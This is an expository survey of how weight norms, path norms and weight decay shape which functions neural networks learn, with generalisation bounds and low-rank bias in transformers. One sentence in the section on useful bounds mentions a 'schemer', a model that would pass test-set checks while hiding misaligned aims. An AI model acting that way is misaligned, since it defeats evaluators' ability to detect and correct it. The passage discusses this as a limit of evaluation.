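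The straight lines joining the consecutive points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 3) have slopes 0, 1, 2 and 0. If the function stays flat beyond the first and last points, its slope changes by 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. No function through these points has a smaller total. Adding a bump between the last two points, by continuing up to a height of 4 and coming back down, would double the total to 8.

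Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the points with straight lines always achieves the minimum norm, if the slopes at the two ends are chosen well. Other functions can achieve it too. Between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ the slope has to rise from 0 to 2, and the norm is the same whether it rises in one jump, in two jumps or gradually. The parabola $(x-1)^2$ and a flat line that turns sharply upward at $x = 1.5$ therefore have the same norm as the straight lines. When Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons on one set of ten points, both reached the minimum of 4.35, but with different functions.

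### How biases break the tie

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, included the biases in the norm. A neuron has its kink where $wx + b = 0$, so a kink at position $t$ requires a bias of $b = -wt$. The length of the vector $(w, b)$ is then $|w|\sqrt{1+t^2}$. If the network also has a free linear term, the representation cost becomes

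$$\int \sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx$$

Kinks far from zero now cost more. The factor $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ also curves upward, so one kink costs less than several kinks with the same total change of slope and the same average position. In the five-point example, this breaks the tie in favor of the function with the fewest kinks:

| Shape between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ | Output at 1.5 | Kinks in the whole function | Cost without biases | Cost with biases |
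|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp turn at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9.93 |
| Parabola | 0.25 | infinitely many | 4 | 9.94 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9.97 |

A function with fewer kinks also has a shorter description, at least in a code that lists each kink's position and change of slope. But the values in the last column differ by less than half a percent, so minimizing the norm favors some of these functions over others only weakly, compared with how strongly it penalizes an unnecessary bump.

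Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum is unique with this penalty. It has the fewest possible kinks if the data contain no run of six or more consecutive points where the line segments joining them keep bending in the same direction. Data from a piecewise linear function can satisfy this condition, but data from a parabola may violate it. They also give a counterexample in which the run is too long. The result needs no such condition for classification with one input.

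Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons. When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left the biases out, the neurons' kinks were spread across many places and the function was smoother. If the initial weights were small, both penalties led to few kinks, which they attribute to a side effect of gradient descent that also limits the biases.

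Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, consider the condition on the data "rather restrictive" and avoid it with a different penalty. They raise each neuron's strength to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and add up the results. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.83 for the function with two kinks and 3.41 for the one with three, a gap of about 20%. For one input, every minimizer of this penalty has the smallest possible total change of slope. If $p$ is small enough for the data, it also has the fewest possible neurons. With several inputs, a small enough $p$ minimizes the number of nonzero input weights and biases among the active neurons. These theorems concern the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find because the training objective has many local minima.

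### Several inputs

With more than one input, each neuron makes a straight crease across the input space instead of a kink at a point. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extended the formula to this case, again without penalizing biases and with a free linear term. They used the Radon transform, which records the integral of a function over every possible line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface. It is also the basis of CT scanning. For a smooth function that fades away quickly enough, with an odd number $d$ of inputs, the cost is proportional to

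$$\int \left|\partial_b^{\,d+1}\, \mathcal{R}f(u, b)\right|\,du\,db$$

where $\mathcal{R}f(u,b)$ is the integral of $f$ over the surface perpendicular to the direction $u$ at distance $b$ from the origin. The formula takes $d+1$ derivatives with respect to that distance, so the more inputs there are, the smoother a function generally has to be for its cost to be finite.

Shrinking a bump to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its width while keeping its height multiplies its cost by $1/\varepsilon$. For three inputs, Ongie and colleagues calculate that the bump $(1 - r^2)^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the center, has a cost of about 46 at radius 1. At radius 0.1, the cost is about 463. A network that memorized its training examples with a narrow spike at each one would therefore need a very large norm.

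Some functions with very short descriptions have infinite cost. One is the pyramid

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|)$$

Ongie and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate this function arbitrarily well everywhere while keeping their weight norm bounded, however many neurons they have. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with five neurons. Four compute $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, and the fifth computes the outer maximum. The weights are all 1 or −1, and the squared norm is 9, not counting the bias. Adding a layer thus reduces the norm needed to represent the pyramid from infinite to small, while the length of its formula stays the same.

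Exact formulas for the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function exist for linear and shallow networks. Jacot (2026) explains in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* that, for deep fully connected networks, a notion of rank describes to a first approximation which functions need only a small norm.

### Classification without weight decay

In classification, gradient descent can favor small weights in a relative sense even while the weights grow without limit. Suppose the labels $y$ are 1 and −1 and the sign of the network's output $f(x)$ is its prediction. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, decreases as correct outputs grow in magnitude. Once a ReLU network without biases classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss, so training never settles at a finite norm.

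Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the direction in which the weights grow. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. The margin is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the training examples, and the normalized margin is

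$$\bar\gamma = \frac{\min_n\, y_n f(x_n)}{\|w\|_2^L}$$

where $w$ now stands for all the weights together. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases. The proof covers gradient descent with small steps on smooth networks, and its continuous-time limit on ReLU networks.

A large normalized margin means a small norm relative to the margin. Rescaling a network to a margin of 1 gives it a norm of $\bar\gamma^{-1/L}$. For two-layer networks, normalized margins of 0.01 and 0.04 correspond to norms of 10 and 5. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest norm with a margin of at least 1. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to many networks that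 are only approximately homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Its proof requires training to reach a lower loss first.

This pressure toward a small norm acts slowly. The norm grows only as $(\log t)^{1/L}$ with training time $t$. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. It reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

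A network can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the smallest norm. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach the global optimum. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they constructed a dataset on which training from random weights has a positive probability of approaching a direction that is not even a local optimum. In their example, one neuron's weights grow without limit while another's stay fixed and become negligible by comparison.

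No comparable general result exists for regression with nonlinear networks. Boursier and Flammarion point to examples in which gradient descent without weight decay favors the function with the fewest neurons over the one with the smallest norm.

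## Path norms and bounds that count weight size instead of parameters

For most deep nonlinear networks, nobody can work out which function has the smallest norm, so theorists have more often asked how much a network with small weights could memorize. A network that could memorize little but still fits its training data has probably learned something that also holds for new examples.

### Capacity and random labels

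The capacity of a class of functions is its ability to fit random labels. To measure it, toss a coin for each of the $m$ training inputs to get labels $\varepsilon_i$ of 1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees with them best. The average agreement over many rounds of tosses is the Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathcal R = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\left[\sup_f\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \varepsilon_i f(x_i)\right]$$

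A class that can produce every pattern of 1 and −1 has a score of at least 1. For suitable losses, the gap between training and test loss is at most about twice the score, plus an allowance for an unlucky sample.

For linear functions $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|_2 \le M$ and inputs of length at most $B$, the score is at most $MB/\sqrt m$. The best $w$ points along the sum of the randomly signed inputs, and its length grows only as $\sqrt m$ because the signed inputs partly cancel. With $M = 5$, $B = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the score is at most 0.05, however many weights the model has.

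An older measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For neural networks it grows with the number of weights. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996), replaced it with the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a labeling only if the outputs clear a threshold by a set distance. Suppose a network has $\ell$ layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, and the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most $A$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the uncertainty in its estimated error rate then shrinks as

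$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $c$ a constant. The number of units does not appear, so even a network with unlimited hidden units has limited capacity. Depth is expensive, however. With four layers, doubling $A$ multiplies the expression by 1,024. Bartlett considered the result a plausible explanation of why networks with more weights than examples generalize, and an argument for weight decay. The full version is Bartlett (1998), in *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks*.

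### The path norm

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, introduced a measure that follows the weights from input to output. For each path through the network, multiply the absolute weights along it, then add up the products:

$$\phi(w) = \sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{e\,\in\,\text{path}} |w_e|$$

A second version squares each product before adding. A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output has four paths:

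| | Original network | First layer doubled, second halved |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into hidden unit 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| Weights into hidden unit 2 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Output weights | 3, 2 | 1.5, 1 |
| Products along the paths | 3, 6, 2, 2 | 3, 6, 2, 2 |
| Path norm | 13 | 13 |
| L2 norm | 4.47 | 5.59 |

Both networks compute the same function and have the same path norm, but their L2 norms differ. The path norm also limits how sensitive the output is to changes in the inputs. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the output changes by at most 1.3.

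Deep networks have far too many paths to list, but we can compute the path norm in one forward pass by replacing every weight with its absolute value and setting every input to 1. In the example, the hidden units then output 3 and 2, and the final output is 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13.

Unlike description length, the path norm does not fall when a computation is reused. A program that computes an intermediate result once and uses it in ten places is shorter than one that computes it ten times. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that splitting a shared unit into separate copies, one for each place that uses it, leaves the sum over paths unchanged. Sharing does lower the L2 norm. Suppose one unit with a single input weight feeds two later units, and the weights along each route multiply to 1. The smallest possible squared norm is then 2.83, compared with 4 for two separate units.

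### How the main bounds grow with depth

Most bounds for deep networks multiply together one norm per layer. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the L2 norm of a layer's weights. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. For $d$ layers, Neyshabur and colleagues obtained a bound on the generalization gap that scales as

$$\frac{B\,2^d\,\prod_{j}\|W_j\|_F}{\sqrt m}$$

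Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the spectral norm instead. Their bound also includes the margin $\gamma$, the amount by which the correct class must beat every other class for a training example to count as correct. Leaving out logarithms, and in its simplest form, it is

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\left(\prod_j \|W_j\|\right)\left(\sum_j\left(\frac{\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

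The product limits how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the correction factor, $\|W_j^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors entering each unit. Dividing it by the spectral norm gives 1 if only one unit has nonzero incoming weights, and a larger number if many units do.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, removed the factor $2^d$. The earlier proof strips off one layer at a time, and each ReLU layer multiplies the bound by 2. Golowich and colleagues take an exponential before stripping the layers and a logarithm afterwards, so the logarithm turns $2^d$ into $d\ln 2$. After some tuning, the factor is $\sqrt{2d\ln 2}+1$. The table shows the factor that depth contributes to each bound, apart from the product of the layer norms. For the spectral bound, it shows the smallest possible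 value, $d^{3/2}$.

| Layers | Neyshabur and colleagues | Bartlett and colleagues | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 11 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 354 | 9.3 |

The product of the layers' norms can still grow exponentially with depth. Ten layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 2, give a product of 1,024. Golowich and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind generally cannot avoid such products. They also give a bound with no separate depth factor, but it shrinks only as $m^{-1/4}$.

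The choice of norm can matter more than the depth factor. For example, a network of ten layers that each copy 100 positive numbers unchanged has a very short description. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10, so the products over all ten layers are 1 and ten billion. With its correction factor, the spectral bound is about 3,200 before dividing by $\gamma\sqrt m$. The path norm is 100, because each copied number adds 1.

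### Testing the bounds on trained networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Counting repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same loss. For more than 40 measures, they checked whether networks with higher values also had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. They scored this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (always the opposite order) to 1 (always the same order).

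| Measure | Across all networks | Changing one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| L2 norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound tended to be higher for networks that generalized better. The L2 norm was nearly useless as a predictor. The path norm did better, though Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure containing only the network's depth would score 0.362 in the first column. That measure would score only 0.11 in the second, so the path norm captures more than depth. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can damage the fit. Networks with low sharpness tolerate imprecise weights, and this tolerance also shortens Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code.

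Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages can hide failures. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, checking whether each measure predicted which experiment in a pair had the larger generalization gap. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one change of settings. Most predicted the effect of training set size well, but none reliably predicted the effects of width and depth. Norm-based measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate. On medical images, *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found that Frobenius-norm measures were the least robust, and path-based and flatness measures the most robust.

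A bound should at least shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different numbers $m$ of MNIST digits, updating the weights after every example. The test error fell as $m^{-0.43}$, while the spectral bound and a related bound grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, so ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 but increased the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

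They also constructed a linear example in which no bound of the usual type can work. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and very many noise coordinates. The classifier's weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example.

1. On a new input, the signal pushes the output by 4 in the correct direction. The noise adds almost nothing, because the noise in different examples hardly overlaps.
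2. On a training input, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain that input's own noise.
3. Reversing the noise in every training input gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur. The classifier gets all of it wrong, since 4 − 32 is negative.

The usual bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they have to hold simultaneously for nearly all datasets and all the classifiers that training might produce, including this classifier paired with the reversed dataset. No such bound can therefore guarantee much less than 100% error, though the true test error is close to zero. The weight norm grows as $\sqrt m$ here, so the standard linear bound never shrinks as $m$ grows.

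Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, although its error on new points was low. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

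### Path norms in modern networks

Early path-norm bounds did not apply to networks with common components such as skip connections and pooling. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the bounds to most ReLU networks in use, but not to the attention layers of transformers. They computed the bound for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. It would have been informative for a path norm of about 10, but the network's path norm was $1.3\times10^{30}$.

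Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, reduced the path norm to about $10^{17}$ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate than the original. Pruning also shortens a sparse code for the weights, so path norm and description length fall together in this case. The squared version of the path norm was only about 250 for the unpruned network, but Gonon and colleagues have no generalization bound that uses it.

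The path norm can also change by a factor of about a million while test error barely changes, as Zhang and Louis (2025) found in *Position* when they trained a larger ResNet on small pictures of clothing. With the smallest training sets, switching from SGD with momentum to Adam at the same learning rate reduced the path norm from roughly 100,000 to roughly 0.1. Lowering Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it back to at least 100,000.

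Recent papers still report problems with the older norm bounds. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes them as generally vacuous, meaning too large to exclude any error rate, and in some cases impossible to compute. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that they require the norms of the trained weights, which theory cannot yet predict. Jacot attributes part of the looseness to norms multiplying when one computation feeds into another, even if the combined computation needs only the sum of their steps.

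A bound that Zhang and Louis tested for comparison did much better. It uses the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. The bound was close to the true error and ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty. The negative logarithm of that probability is a code length for the labels, so this bound is closer to description length than to weight norm. But it does not account for the optimizer, and the approximation used to calculate it leaves out how networks learn new features during training.

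### Useful bounds and the choice of solution

Pressure toward small norms could determine which solution training finds even if the norm doesn't give a useful bound. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the learned weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, like the smallest-norm solution in linear regression, but no norm bound explains why they generalize.

Dziugaite and colleagues discuss support vector machines, linear classifiers defined as having the smallest-norm weights that give a margin of at least 1. The preference for small norms therefore completely determines which solution is chosen. But if someone multiplies the weights by ten after training, the norm and the bound become ten times larger while every prediction stays the same. Changing the norm after training therefore cannot show how the preference for small norms affected the solution during training.

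A norm can also track difficulty in networks trained without weight decay. Bartlett and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with correct and with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely followed the gap between training and test error, but the L2 norm did not. Adding L2 regularization did not visibly change the margins relative to the spectral bound and had little effect on generalization.

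Changing only the decay coefficient is a more direct test of selection. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the decay coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.735 with the generalization gap, while the networks' final L2 norm had a rank correlation of only 0.124. Weight decay apparently changed what the networks learned in a way that the size of their weights did not reflect.

Even that experiment compares networks by a single number. A schemer would also do well on a test set that resembles its training data, so a tight bound on test error could not rule out a schemer. Nor is a loose bound evidence that training would produce one.

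## Depth and the preference for low rank

Deep linear networks, which apply no nonlinear operation between layers, are simple enough that an exact formula gives the smallest weight norm needed to compute a given map. The formula shows that depth reduces the norm needed for low-rank maps relative to other maps.

### Rank in a small matrix

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. Compare

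$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The identity matrix $I$ copies its two inputs, so its output can be any pair of numbers and its rank is 2. The matrix $J$ outputs the sum of the inputs twice, so all its outputs lie on one line and its rank is 1.

Every matrix rotates or reflects its input, stretches it along each axis, and then rotates or reflects it again. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The singular values are (1, 1) for $I$ and (2, 0) for $J$. The squared L2 norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which is 2 for $I$ and 4 for $J$.

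Trained weight matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers often use the effective rank, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the singular values divided by their sum. Singular values of (1, 1) give 2, (3, 1) give 1.75 and (2, 0) give 1.

Low rank can shorten a description. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 can be written as the product of two thin matrices with 20,000 numbers in total, instead of a million. But a full-rank matrix can also have a short description, as the identity matrix does. A later section discusses this conflict between low rank and description length.

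### Why decay on factors favors low rank

A linear network with $L$ layers multiplies its input by the product $W = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1$. Many sets of factors give the same product, and weight decay favors the ones with the smallest total squared norm.

1. Suppose each layer is a single positive number and the numbers must multiply to $s$. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to $s^{1/L}$. The sum is then $L s^{2/L}$.
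2. For a matrix with singular values $s_i$, the layers can share the work in the same way along each direction. Every layer stretches direction $i$ by $s_i^{1/L}$, and the first and last layers also perform the rotations, which do not affect the norm.
3. Mixing the directions cannot lower the total. For two layers this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, cites a 2021 paper by Dai, Karzand and Srebro for the general formula.

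The smallest total squared norm is therefore

$$\min \sum_{l=1}^{L} \|W_l\|_2^2 = L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$$

where $\|W_l\|_2$ is the L2 norm of the layer's weights.

| Layers | Cost of $I$, singular values (1, 1) | Cost of $J$, singular values (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.5 |

With one layer, the identity has the smaller squared weight norm; with two, the matrices tie; and with more, the matrix of rank 1 has the smaller one. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) approximates the formula for large $L$ as $L$ times the rank plus twice the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero singular values. In a network with 100 layers, using one more direction adds about 100 to the squared norm, while doubling the strength of a direction already in use adds only about 1.4.

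Weight decay can lower the rank even with two layers. The penalty is then twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values and acts on them as the L1 norm acts on individual weights. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) worked out the result in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* for a two-layer linear network with squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the network has enough hidden units, a singular value $s$ of the target map becomes $s - \lambda$ when it exceeds the decay coefficient $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, target values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With a single matrix, the same decay would divide all five values by 1.5 and leave the rank at 5.

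### A notion of rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot extended the idea to deep fully connected networks with ReLU and similar units. The bottleneck rank of a function is the smallest $k$ for which the function can be computed in two stages, with only $k$ numbers passing from the first to the second. A function of 50 inputs that depends only on their sum has a bottleneck rank of 1, however complicated that dependence is.

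A very deep network can compute such a function by using some layers for the first stage, some for the second, and the rest to copy the $k$ numbers forward. Copying takes $k$ weights of 1, so each copying layer adds $k$ to the squared norm. For example, 90 copying layers add 90 if $k = 1$ and 360 if $k = 4$. The contribution of the two stages stays fixed as the network gets deeper, so the smallest squared norm divided by $L$ approaches a limit of at most $k$.

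Jacot also proved a lower limit, the Jacobian rank, defined as the largest rank of the function's matrix of slopes at any input. The Jacobian and bottleneck ranks are equal for many functions, but Jacot gives an example where the Jacobian rank is 1 and the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectures that the cost per layer always approaches the bottleneck rank.

The preference for low rank can be too strong. A function of rank 1 can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto separate points on a line, then mapping the line to a curve that passes through the correct outputs. If the network is deep enough, the solution with the smallest norm is therefore close to rank 1, even if the true function has a higher rank. Such a function needs a long description, because the curve depends on every training example.

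More data counteracts this. The path has to become steeper as examples are added, which raises the norm needed to represent it, while the norm needed for the true function stays the same. Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, and the middle layers represented the data in roughly four dimensions. In these experiments gradient descent never found a solution whose rank was too low, even in very deep networks, probably because it stopped at one of many local minima. The smallest-norm solution therefore doesn't reliably predict what training finds.

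The argument assumes that copying a layer's input adds to the weight norm. Transformers have residual connections, which copy the input without using any weights, so the result does not directly apply to them. Jacot's later theorem about circuit size, which the next section explains, uses residual networks and a different measure of weight size.

Weight decay can also produce low-rank layers without great depth. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that, once training with weight decay has converged, the weight matrices of certain ReLU-type networks have low rank on average, and that stronger decay lowers it further. In its experiments, low rank appeared even in networks that had few layers and misclassified many examples, so it does not show that a network has learned the task.

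### Attention layers

Transformers contain products of two matrices in their attention layers, where each token (a word or piece of a word) collects information from other tokens. Each attention head computes how strongly a token with vector $y$ attends to a token with vector $x$ from the score

$$x^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, y$$

In an attention head, the key matrix $W_K$ and the query matrix $W_Q$ affect the score only through their product. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, also act as a product. The two-layer formula therefore applies to both products, so an L2 penalty on the separate matrices favors a small nuclear norm for each product.

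Kobayashi and colleagues proved that the two penalties have matching local minima, up to the highest rank the head's size allows. They also showed that the equivalence begins long before training converges. The penalties are equal when the factors $A = W_K$ and $B = W_Q$ are balanced, meaning that $AA^\top = BB^\top$. In the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, the loss changes $AA^\top$ and $BB^\top$ equally, while the penalty shrinks any difference between them exponentially, by a factor of $e$ every half decay timescale. AdamW has no such guarantee, but in their experiments the imbalance also disappeared, and faster with stronger decay.

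They then trained language models with 125 million weights on 10 billion tokens. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The usual decay coefficient of 0.1 clearly reduced the rank of both products. With a decay of 0.1 on the feed-forward layers, raising the attention decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered the test perplexity only from 11.72 to 11.67, with standard errors of at most 0.03. Raising the feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25, with none on attention, lowered it from 12.00 to 11.63. Most of the benefit of weight decay in these models therefore did not come from low-rank attention.

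In the released 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the query and key matrices were nearly balanced and the two penalties were almost equal, as the theory predicts. Determining how much weight decay lowered the rank would require a comparison with a version trained without it.

### Rank in trained language models

Later measurements showed a weaker effect at the default setting. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens and measured rank in the same way, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. With a decay coefficient of 0.1, both attention products remained close to full rank. A coefficient of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product stayed stable up to a coefficient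 of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

Training time alone cannot explain the result, because the fully trained OLMo-2 model of the same size, which saw far more data, was also close to full rank. But the short runs may have contributed. At the peak learning rate of 0.0004, a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 gives a decay timescale of 25,000 steps, and the run had only about 14,300.

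Weight decay can instead raise the effective rank of a matrix that is not part of such a product. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and found that stronger decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token. They suggest that decay counteracts the influence of frequent tokens, whose repeated updates push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Models with a higher effective rank did not reliably perform better.

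*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that language models may need many directions to memorize rare words, whereas an image classifier with ten classes may not. Still, language models can work with a much lower rank than they usually have. Ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values of a matrix by the same factor. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) instead subtracted roughly the same amount from each. In a model with 257 million weights, this reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, while the validation loss rose by 1.1%.

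The optimizer affects rank too. Muon is an optimizer that gives all directions of a matrix update roughly equal strength. In small language models, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that Muon preserved stable rank, which is low when the largest singular value dominates, while AdamW caused it to collapse. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a similar difference in attention weights throughout pretraining. The rank of a trained matrix is therefore weak evidence about weight decay unless the models being compared used the same optimizer.

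### What gradient descent minimizes without weight decay

Gradient descent on a product of matrices often finds low-rank solutions even without a penalty. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied this with matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. They trained a product of two matrices to match the known entries, and the completed matrices had a low nuclear norm. They conjectured that, with small enough steps and a starting point close enough to zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. If so, training would minimize the norm of the factors without weight decay.

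In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) extended the main theorem behind the conjecture to matrix products of any depth. The theorem's result is the same at every depth, but in their experiments deeper products recovered low-rank matrices more accurately. They came to doubt that any norm could describe which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

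*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gave a counterexample. In it, a 4-by-4 matrix can be completed with rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, or with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Starting from almost zero, gradient descent in the continuous-time limit converges to the rank-1 solution, although its norm is 50 times larger.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a smaller example in which the norm has no limit at all. Three entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are known, and the fourth is free:

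$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

| $x$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Among the exact solutions, $x = 0$ has the smallest nuclear norm. It also has the smallest value of the cost formula for every depth, so an L2 penalty on the factors favors it too. But $x = 0$ has the highest effective rank, and only by letting $x$ grow without limit can the matrix approach rank 1. Training a product of two or more matrices on this problem goes as follows:

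1. Every exact solution has the determinant $x \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$.
2. With a balanced start and infinitely small steps, the determinant of the product never changes sign during training. For common random starting weights, it is positive with probability one half.
3. Suppose it starts positive, and call the learned entries $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row. Then $ad$ must always stay greater than $bc$.
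4. As the fit improves, $b$ and $c$ approach 1 and $d$ approaches 0. The product $ad$ must still exceed $bc$, which is close to 1, so $a$ has to grow. By the time $d$ has fallen to 0.01, $a$ is about 100 or more.
5. As the loss goes to zero, $a$ grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix. The effective rank falls toward 1.

The effect also occurs when the known entry is close to zero but not exactly zero. If it is 0.01, the norm stays finite, but $x$ still has to reach about 100. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, Razin and Cohen also saw the free entry grow as the loss fell, especially with three or more layers. They suggest that rank describes gradient descent's preference better than any norm does.

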